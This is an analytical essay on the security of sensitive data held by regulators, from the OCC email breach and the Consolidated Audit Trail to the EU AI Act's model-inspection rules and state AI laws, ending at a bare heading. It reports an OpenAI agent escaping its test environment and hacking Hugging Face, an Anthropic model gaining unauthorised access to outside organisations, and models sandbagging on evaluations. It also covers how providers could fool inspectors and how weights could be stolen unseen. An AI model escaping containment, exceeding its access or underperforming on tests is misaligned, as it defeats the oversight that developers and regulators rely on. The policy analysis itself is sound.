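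The OCC disabled the account the next day, but the intruder had been reading the agency's email since about May 2023. Banking Dive reported that the intruder obtained roughly 150,000 emails from more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers.

The service account was a single point of compromise for those mailboxes. The OCC also had two systems built for receiving banks' files, and its outside investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved from email into the agency's other systems. The material leaked from copies that people had emailed. An AI regulator could store model weights securely and still have its test results stolen this way, because inspectors discuss their work by email.

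The OCC (2025) confirmed in a news release that the stolen emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The release quoted the OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, who blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal warnings that staff had missed. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that banks regularly sent the OCC descriptions of their cyber defences and assessments of their weaknesses. Some also passed on the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for information that can reveal whom counter-terrorism investigators are watching. In mid-April 2025 the OCC was still reading the stolen emails and had not told the banks whether they included any of this material.

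The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) requires banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. When the OCC itself was breached, it took two weeks to tell the public, and its first notice mentioned "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". It declared a major incident six weeks later, and some banks learned how bad the breach was from a Bloomberg story.

JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup continued to send information electronically. Robertson and colleagues noted that Citigroup was under an OCC consent order and therefore under tighter supervision than its rivals. Banking Dive's source said Citigroup continued because it had not been emailing classified information.

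David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the pause a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's power to examine banks. That seems too strong, since examiners working inside the banks could still see what they needed. But a breach can expose the information a regulator already holds and also lead companies to stop sending more. AI developers might not be able to pause as the banks did, because Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would impose daily fines on any that stopped handing over material.

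### Leaving the files at the bank

In June 2025 four financial trade groups, including SIFMA, wrote to the Treasury secretary about the OCC breach and a separate one at the Treasury itself, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered through an outside supplier in 2024. The groups argued that regulators attract attackers because they are "concentrated repositories" of many firms' secrets (SIFMA, 2025). They wanted regulators to stop collecting the most sensitive documents by email and online portal, and to delete the ones they had. Examiners would instead read them on the bank's premises or on its computers, with controls to limit copying and printing.

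The groups had other reasons to want this. In the same letter, they complained that examinations took too much of their members' time and asked for fewer examinations. But some of their complaints bear on security. Staff reported about 100 requests for information before a typical examination and another 75 to 100 during it. A quarter of the requests made during the examination duplicated those of other agencies, and each duplicate means the same confidential information is held in one more place.

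The regulators largely agreed. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) set out a common procedure for handling network diagrams, detailed results of test attacks, specific security weaknesses and plans for replacing senior executives. A bank tells its examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive. If the examiners agree, they can read the documents on site, view them directly on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version. Examiners can still take a copy when they need one for the official record.

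The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* welcomed the change and said it would not make supervision less effective. The institute lobbies for banks, and the procedure was too new for anyone to know whether that was true. A week later the institute proposed going further. PYMNTS's *BPI Urges New Safeguards for Sharing Sensitive Financial Data With Regulators* describes a framework in which banks would give oral briefings on the most sensitive matters instead of complete files. Those files could then not be stolen from the regulator. But an examiner who has only heard a summary must trust the bank's account, and has nothing to compare it with if the bank later tells a different story. That would be a serious loss for AI safety logs, whose purpose is to show afterwards what a developer knew.

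The three agencies also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), counts the 72 hours from discovery. Under the joint statement, they start only once the agency has reason to believe a breach occurred and has identified the affected banks. In 2025 the OCC was still identifying the affected banks two months after it had shut the intruder out, so under this promise the banks might not have been warned much sooner.

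### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The closest existing model for a compulsory AI log is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build it because trading had become fast and automatic and no single record showed an order's path from one market to another. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how it works.

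1. A broker that receives an order reports it to the central database with an identifier.
2. If the broker sends the order on to another firm or an exchange, both ends report the transfer. Each later change, cancellation or trade gets its own report.
3. The database links the identifiers like a daisy chain and gives the whole sequence one number, so that a regulator can see everything that happened to the order.

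Cancelled orders matter as much as completed ones. In "spoofing", a trader tries to move the price by placing orders they don't intend to fill and then cancelling them. The SEC's older system for requesting data covers only completed trades, so it would miss this. An AI log would need to be similarly broad, because an investigator may learn more from a request the model refused than from one it answered.

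That breadth made the system expensive. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the actual total for 2024 was 154 trillion. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 12 years after the SEC had ordered it. The SEC had expected running it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Cost cutting reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

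Under the original plan, the database would also have held every customer's identity. Critics objected on privacy and security grounds, and one industry group argued that collecting this information violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The SEC yielded to the objections in three steps.

| Date | What the exchanges no longer had to collect |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' Social Security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
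| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the United States |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreigners, companies and authorised traders, and employers' identification numbers |

The January decision also let the exchanges delete the names and addresses they had already gathered. The database gives each customer a code, so regulators can still follow one customer across brokers and markets, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. Someone who stole the whole database would get the codes and trades but no list of names.

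This arrangement makes regulators depend more on the older request system, and the law firm Katten reports criticism that this system sends Social Security numbers without encryption. A code is also weaker protection than it looks, because anyone who knows a few of a fund's trades might be able to find its code and then read its other trades.

Removing names from an AI developer's usage logs would be harder than removing them from trade records. A trade record has a fixed set of fields, so the SEC could remove the name field. People tell chatbots their names, employers and illnesses in the middle of a conversation, where no field marks them.

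Even with the names removed, *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade group SIFMA, calls the database "a rich target for hackers" because the orders alone are very sensitive. SIFMA objects most to bulk downloads, which let regulators copy large parts of the data to their own systems. In April 2026 the SEC listed 27 exchanges and associations behind the audit trail, and their names suggest about ten separate groups. Suppose each group kept a copy with a 1% chance of theft per year, an invented figure, and the risks were independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single shared system that was equally well guarded. A theft from the shared system might expose more data, though, since a download need not contain everything.

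SIFMA wants such a shared workspace, which the SEC proposed in 2020. The SEC describes the existing security requirements as robust. They include encryption, a second proof of identity at login, and limits on which staff can see the data. The SEC has also asked the public how to stop someone inside a regulator from using the database to watch a person for political or personal reasons. Encryption and login checks would do little to prevent that, because the insider would have permission to use the database.

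Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database, which 29 exchanges and associations now run for it, and funding it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Many of the brokers who call the database a target want the SEC to take over, so they evidently do not think the exchanges are safer custodians than the government.

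### The European Commission's web-hosting account

The theft from the European Commission in March 2026 began with Trivy, a program that developers use to search their software for known flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through normal updates. On 19 March, according to CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, the attackers used it to obtain a secret key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account. They searched for more secrets and created a second key, which they attached to an existing user to attract less notice.

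The Commission's security staff saw unusual traffic on 24 March and cut off the access by the next day. The Commission disclosed the attack on 27 March, and a day later the extortion group ShinyHunters published about 92 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB unpacked. The account hosted websites on the europa.eu domain, and the data came from the sites of up to 71 clients, 42 of them inside the Commission and the rest other EU bodies. The data included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of these were automatic notifications with little content, but some may have quoted messages from members of the public.

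The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved to other accounts, although the stolen key gave them management rights over some of those accounts.

This breach is weak evidence about how well the Commission would protect an AI developer's secrets. The data came from a service for public websites. A careful agency would keep confidential filings elsewhere, and attackers who can get into the website service may be unable to reach them. The Commission's internal systems were not affected, but this does not prove that they are secure, because the attackers may never have tried them. *European Commission Reports Cyber Intrusion and Data Theft*, by Kovacs, also mentions a separate intrusion, reported in February, that may have exposed personal details of Commission staff.

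The theft is more relevant to credentials. The Commission has powers to inspect AI models, and its inspectors may need keys or logins to do so. If they store these where automatic tools can read them, a tampered update could steal them too, giving the thieves access to a developer's system instead of a web host. How quickly staff notice a breach also matters a great deal. The attackers at the Commission had access for five or six days, and the intruder at the OCC had it for about 21 months.

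### Unnoticed breaches and quiet years

Some collections of industrial secrets have lasted a long time without a known loss. The chemical-plant tool ran for more than 16 years before the 2024 intrusion, apparently with no earlier break-in on the public record, and CISA has never confirmed that any plant's file was taken. If the chance of a break-in had been 17% a year, the chance of going 16 years without one would have been about 1 in 20. At 5% a year, it would have been 44%. The record therefore makes terrible security unlikely, but it is consistent with a level of risk that would worry most companies.

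Brokers only began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail in stages in 2020, and there appears to be no public report of a theft from it.

Clean records like these mean only that nobody has noticed and disclosed a break-in. A survey of US regulators at the end of 2024 would have counted the OCC as safe, although an intruder had been in its email for 19 months. Outsiders alerted the OCC and CISA to their breaches, which the agencies might otherwise have taken longer to notice. A regulator that discovers a breach may still fail to tell the companies concerned. SIFMA's letter cites an inspector general's finding that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a breach in 2023, still had no defined process in 2025 for notifying affected companies.

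Lists of famous breaches also make regulators look worse than they are, because newspapers don't report that an agency kept its files safe for another year. As an invented example, suppose that 100 regulators held company secrets for ten years and the public heard of eight thefts, which would suggest that each regulator had a 0.8% chance of a theft per year. If another eight thefts went unnoticed, the true figure would be 1.6%, or about 15% over a decade. Nobody seems to have collected the real numbers. An agency with copies of the leading AI models would probably attract more capable thieves than the average regulator does, so even an accurate average would understate its risk.

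## The European Commission's power to inspect AI models

The American regulators that suffered break-ins had collected documents from companies. The European Commission can demand access to working AI models as well as documents. This power comes from the EU's AI Act, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office. The Act covers all "providers", which are companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task.

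Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission two grounds for evaluating a model. Its AI Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate dangers to the EU as a whole from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and this does not require an earlier request for information to have fallen short. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states have seats.

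Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

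### What inspectors can reach

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may ask for access to:

- the model, through an API
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the model's state while it runs, which inspectors may change as well as read
- anything that the provider's employees can reach.

Changing a model's running state is a research technique. An inspector who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test could try to suppress the internal signal that goes with that recognition, then rerun the test and compare the answers.

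The list is open-ended, so the Commission could ask for something no employee has, such as a tool built for the inspection. Its requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the provider may not impose limits that seriously hinder that evaluation.

### From dialogue to fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks and formal questions do not settle the matter, an inspection would go roughly like this:

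1. The AI Office consults the AI Board. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission adopts an access decision. The decision gives the legal basis, the reasons, the components the Commission wants, the technical means and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection.
3. The provider opens access by the deadline, or asks for more time and gives its reasons before the deadline passes.
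4. Commission staff or outside experts run their tests.
5. If the Commission then wants to impose a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that distrusted the Commission's security could not stop sending material, the way JPMorgan Chase did with its regulator, without risking a fine.

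An access decision sets a deadline for the provider to let inspectors in, but the regulation requires no minimum notice before access begins and has no general rule for when it must end. An inspector's login is in effect a temporary audit key, but it stays valid indefinitely if nobody cancels it.

Article 14 addresses duration for one kind of access, "real or near real-time information shared through APIs". The Commission decides how and for how long the provider shares this information, which the regulation does not define. It might be the output of a test in progress or a continuous feed from the provider's own monitoring. The feed would be far more sensitive because it could include what users were asking.

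### Outside experts and secrecy

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It may choose them from a standing list, from the Act's scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and funding, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain "appropriate security protocols" throughout the appointment.

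Each expert is another custodian, and some may become attractive targets. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), that one expert could evaluate several competing providers. The final regulation still permits this. Someone who broke into that expert's computer might find notes on the weaknesses of every model the expert had tested. But very few people are qualified to do this work, so banning this could leave the Commission with nobody to appoint.

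Article 9 of the regulation forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets, with some exceptions. A company accused of breaking the Act may send named outside lawyers and technical experts to read the case file without redactions, including documents that other companies supplied. If the Commission decides that information a company calls secret is not secret, or that disclosing it matters more than protecting it, the company has one week to object.

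Article 9 covers information that the Commission obtains for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission can inspect a model before it opens such proceedings, and material from that early inspection depends on Article 78 of the Act for protection. According to CCIA Europe, Article 78 requires authorities to have adequate cybersecurity and to request only data they strictly need.

These rules mostly forbid officials from revealing secrets and do little to stop thieves. CCIA Europe asked for a strong cybersecurity provision covering both the Commission and its experts. The final regulation sets security duties for the experts but none for the Commission's own systems, although thieves had copied data from the Commission's web-hosting account four months earlier.

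### Whether a copy can leave the provider

Nothing in the regulation requires a provider to hand over a copy of its weights, and nothing forbids the Commission to ask for one.

Article 2 consistently refers to "access", and some of the items it lists, such as the hosting infrastructure, can be inspected only on the provider's own machines. Running a large model also takes specialised computers, which the provider already has, so the Commission would often have a practical reason to leave the weights with the provider.

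Other provisions suggest that the Commission could take a copy of the model. The access decision sets the technical means, and a transfer is one such means. If some employees can download the weights, an inspector with the same access can too. A provider that offered only supervised viewing might have to show that this did not impede the evaluation. The main protection is the requirement that access be appropriate to the purpose, together with the strict-necessity rule in Article 78. A provider could rely on those standards in court, but by then the Commission might already have the copy.

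Source code is more likely to leave the provider's systems. Article 7 provides for the possibility that providers will submit it to the Commission when they answer preliminary findings, and Article 14 normally requires them to send it digitally.

The Commission has reason to keep what it receives because it has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. CCIA Europe wanted experts to delete what they held when their contracts ended, but the regulation contains no such rule for the experts or the Commission.

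### Why nobody can replace stolen weights

Replacing a stolen key shuts out the thief because the key is separate from what it protects, but a developer has no similar remedy for stolen model weights, which are themselves the thing worth protecting.

| What the thief takes | What the owner can do | What the thief still has |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector's login | Cancel it | Anything already downloaded |
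| A signature key | Revoke it and issue another | Signatures already forged |
| An encryption key | Use a new key from then on | Old messages, if the thief recorded them |
| Model weights | Train a different model | A working copy of the old model |

The loss of recorded messages is also irreversible, but the number of messages is fixed, whereas a stolen model can do new work every day for anyone the thief shares it with. The police might seize the thief's computers, but this would not help against a foreign intelligence service or a thief who had made a second copy.

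A stolen model gives a commercial rival less of an advantage over time, because the developer's newer models improve while the copy stays the same. But a model that is good at finding software flaws stays dangerous until the flaws it can find are fixed.

The most important sentence in the regulation may be the one about logs, because a model can be stolen quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Reading a log the following week might identify the thief, but it cannot recover the weights. The useful safeguard is an alarm that goes off during the copying and gets someone to cut the connection.

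### From the March draft to the July text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026. Article 2 of the draft, which PPC Land (2026) quotes, let the Commission require a provider to "disable and remove" any logging that could record the Commission's access. Article 2(3) of the final version covers only disabling. Both versions allow the Commission to use this power only "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process".

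Dropping "and remove" helps providers a little, because a company can switch a disabled logging program back on when the inspectors leave. "Remove" might have meant uninstalling the program or even deleting its existing records.

Several other provisions changed too:

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about an expert | Providers had no formal way to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
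| Experts' conflicts of interest | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Real-time sharing | The Commission defines the methods | The Commission still defines them, but may first invite the provider's suggestions |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected to the phrase "all levels of access granted to employees" because what employees can access differs from company to company. It wanted access that was "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Commission kept the reference to employees and made it explicitly non-exhaustive. It also required that access be appropriate to the objectives, which is weaker than "necessary". The Commission was much more willing to compromise on procedure than on the extent of its access.

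### Switching off the logs

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, makes the best case for Article 2(3). In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argues that a provider that could monitor the Commission's tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

Uuk gives no example of a provider doing this, but it would not be hard. If inspectors spent Monday asking a model about nerve agents, the provider could read the log that evening and tighten its filter on that subject overnight. On Tuesday the inspectors would be testing a safer product than the public had been using.

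Even with the logs disabled, the provider could still trick inspectors. It probably set up their accounts, so it could give those accounts a more cautious version of the model. Inspectors might catch this by asking the same questions through an ordinary subscription.

Uuk also argues that outside testing through an API misses risks, and cites METR's 2025 preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR acknowledged that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", so the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. Uuk concludes that detecting this would have required access to the model's internal reasoning.

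That is a good argument for letting inspectors see model internals, but it has no bearing on the logs, because a model that underperforms when it recognises a test will do so whether or not the company is recording the session. Inspectors can also read a model's reasoning on the developer's own machines, so the argument doesn't require a copy of the weights to leave the company.

CCIA Europe wanted to delete the Commission's power to have logging switched off during an evaluation. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and providers use logs to record access and watch for intruders. Switching off logging might also break rules that data protection or financial regulators enforce. CCIA Europe suggested using binding promises and controlled test environments to keep the evaluation confidential instead.

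CCIA Europe represents the technology industry, and companies under investigation have an interest in knowing what inspectors are looking at. It is still right about the purpose of logs, and Commission officials seem to agree in other contexts. On 31 July, 11 days after the Commission adopted the regulation, senior officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

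The dispute resembles one from the 1990s. Uuk's argument resembles the police's case for secret access, which was that suspects who know what investigators are looking at can change their behaviour. CCIA Europe's argument resembles the reply from Abelson and colleagues, who wanted the key owner to be able to watch for misuse and considered audit a very important safeguard.

An AI developer under inspection has a motive to cheat on the test, but it is also the party most likely to notice if someone uses an inspector's login to steal model weights. If logging is disabled, the developer may not be able to tell an inspector from a thief who has stolen the inspector's password. In Athens, the intruders had to write code to suppress the switches' logs and alarms. Under a broad order to disable logging, the provider would turn off the logs itself, so intruders would not need code to suppress them.

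Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that there is a 1% chance that someone steals an inspector's login during an evaluation, and that the provider's alarms would stop four out of five such thieves. Turning off the alarms would then raise the chance of losing the weights this way from 0.2% to 1%.

The two sides mostly worry about different logs. A provider can adapt its model to a test if it knows what the inspectors asked and how the model replied. To detect theft, it needs to know who connected, from where, and how much data left. It could stop recording the questions and answers but keep recording connections and outgoing traffic, where a two-terabyte transfer would stand out. The provider would still learn something about the evaluation, such as which days the inspectors worked and perhaps which components they opened. That seems a minor drawback compared with losing the ability to detect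 theft.

The words "to the extent necessary" support this narrow approach but do not guarantee it, because the Commission sets the scope of the order and decides what its own tests need. The regulation also does not require the Commission to keep its own log. If the provider's log were off and the Commission kept none, nobody could later establish what an inspector or an intruder had done. CISA faced a similar problem after the break-in at its chemical-plant system, which had recorded too little to rule out a theft.

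### How many of the 1990s demands return

The three demands that the cryptographers blamed for most of the danger in key recovery were secret access, adoption in every product, and speed.

The provider knows about access under Article 92, because the request must state its purpose and reasons. Article 2(3) restores some of the secrecy of escrow, since a provider could know that inspectors had access without knowing what they were doing. Inspectors with an employee's level of access might be able to see users' conversations, and the regulation does not require anyone to tell those users.

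The Commission's power under Article 92 covers a whole industry but does not require an access mechanism in every product. To use it, the Commission must adopt a decision about a particular model and explain it. The 1990s key escrow plans, by contrast, would have altered products that mostly belonged to people nobody would ever investigate. A provider might still build an inspection interface in advance because it fears a short deadline, and then leave it running.

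The regulation is more flexible on speed than the old two-hour deadline for recovery agents. An access decision could give a provider weeks to comply, and the provider can ask for longer. The clause on real-time sharing is closer to the old demand, which Abelson and colleagues also described as "near real-time". A live feed would need a lasting network connection between the provider and the Commission, the kind of link the cryptographers warned about.

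So the regime imposes none of the demands in full. In a particular case, the Commission can impose something like two of them by ordering a live feed and having the logs switched off.

### The powers in use by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

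The AI Office sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. If the formal answers were also insufficient, the AI Office could move to a compliance inspection under Article 92. The companies might contest an inspection because, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted, it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

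In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

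There appears to be no public report of an inspection under Article 92 by that date. The closest parallel is testing by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by 10 September had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Cornelißen gives no legal basis for those tests, and the companies may have agreed to them voluntarily. There is therefore no known case of the regulation's safeguards being applied, and nobody outside the Commission can say how broadly it would order a provider to disable its logs.

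Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Resident inspectors would have less need to take copies away, but they would need permanent access. Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because a company's claim that a model is safe depends on choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. An inspector could examine every weight in a model without learning why the company stopped testing it.

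## Records that AI developers must keep

An inspection shows officials how a model behaves at the time, but they need records to learn what its developer knew six months earlier. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require AI companies to make, keep or submit certain records. These records mostly concern tests, risk assessments and accidents, and none of the laws requires chatbot companies in general to store what their users type. The best-known compulsory storage of conversations resulted from a copyright lawsuit.

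### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or identifying people by their faces, or because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval. A general-purpose model, which the European Commission can inspect under Article 92, is not high-risk in itself, but a company can build a high-risk system on one.

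According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice dangers and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its daily operation. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

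The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have the same minimum, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. If an employer and its software supplier both hold the logs of a hiring system, a thief can steal them from whichever has weaker security.

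Test reports are part of a system's technical documentation, which developers must keep for much longer. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, puts the minimum at ten years after the system goes on sale.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a national authority must send a reasoned request to get a provider's logs, and can get only those the provider controls. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office stronger powers over the companies it supervises directly, including daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company answers a request or submits to an inspection. The AI Office may use the information it obtains this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain records by asking the authority that supervises the product.

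None of these logging duties applies yet. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027, make no significant design changes, and never have to keep these logs.

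### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Law Commentary, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*).

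AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. The three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report with each new model and a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and control catastrophic risks.

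| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must keep | Text it redacts from published documents, for 5 years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and 5 years more |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
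| Summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Normally every 3 months | Normally every 3 months | Normally every 3 months |
| Can the public request these reports? | No | No | No |

An incident report can be very short, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The quarterly summaries are probably more sensitive, because they cover models the company uses internally, perhaps before release, and the risk of a model getting around its controls. All three states tell their officials to restrict access to these summaries, but none of the laws sets a technical standard for storing them or a date for deleting them.

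Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so journalists and competitors can't get them by request, but officials can still share them within government. California and Illinois let officials forward the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may forward reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and "may consider" those risks. Before any forwarding, a developer covered by all three laws sends its incident reports to four offices.

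The Illinois General Assembly was more careful with the annual audit, which begins in 2028. An auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Officials receive the auditor's report with the developer's redactions, and they still get a redacted version if they ask for access. This leaves little for a thief to steal from the state, but officials depend on the auditor to tell them what the redacted passages contain, and a developer that redacts too much is hard to challenge.

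### Missing test results and unreported thefts

None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to keep its detailed test results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed that year, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed and five years afterwards. The amended act dropped the requirement.

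There was a security argument for dropping the record-keeping requirement. Anyone who stole repeatable instructions for testing whether a model would help make a weapon could try the same questions on other models. But the records would have stayed with the developer, which needs most of them for its own work anyway, so the requirement would have added risk mainly by making the developer keep them longer. Investigators lose more than security gains, because an Illinois auditor can ask for any relevant test result, but the developer cannot produce one it has already deleted.

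All three laws require the developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The developer chooses its own measures and must then follow them. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The Illinois act requires safeguards for weights through the framework, which becomes compulsory in January 2028, although Nee describes the act as requiring them from January 2027.

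The reporting rules are weaker. Under all three laws, unauthorised access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, or if the event also fits another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. The 2025 version of New York's act would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours of learning of it, if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm.

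State incident reports could have shown how often thieves already steal from AI developers, but under the current definitions they will leave out most thefts.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so its past answers were evidence. OpenAI normally destroyed a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

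On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep and store separately all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it, and it had no end date.

In a public statement that June, OpenAI said the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as business customers who used its models through the ordinary programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version, or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their questions and answers. The exemptions therefore favoured institutions that had bought special terms, and did not protect a person who had, for example, asked ChatGPT about a medical problem and then deleted the conversation.

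OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to keep conversations, and Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could again delete conversations as usual from 26 September, but it continued to store those it had already set aside.

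The order ran for 136 days and also stopped OpenAI from destroying the conversations it still held from the previous 30 days of user deletions. By the end, OpenAI had about 166 days of deleted conversations instead of the usual 30, or roughly five and a half times as many if users deleted them at a steady rate.

### Twenty million conversations

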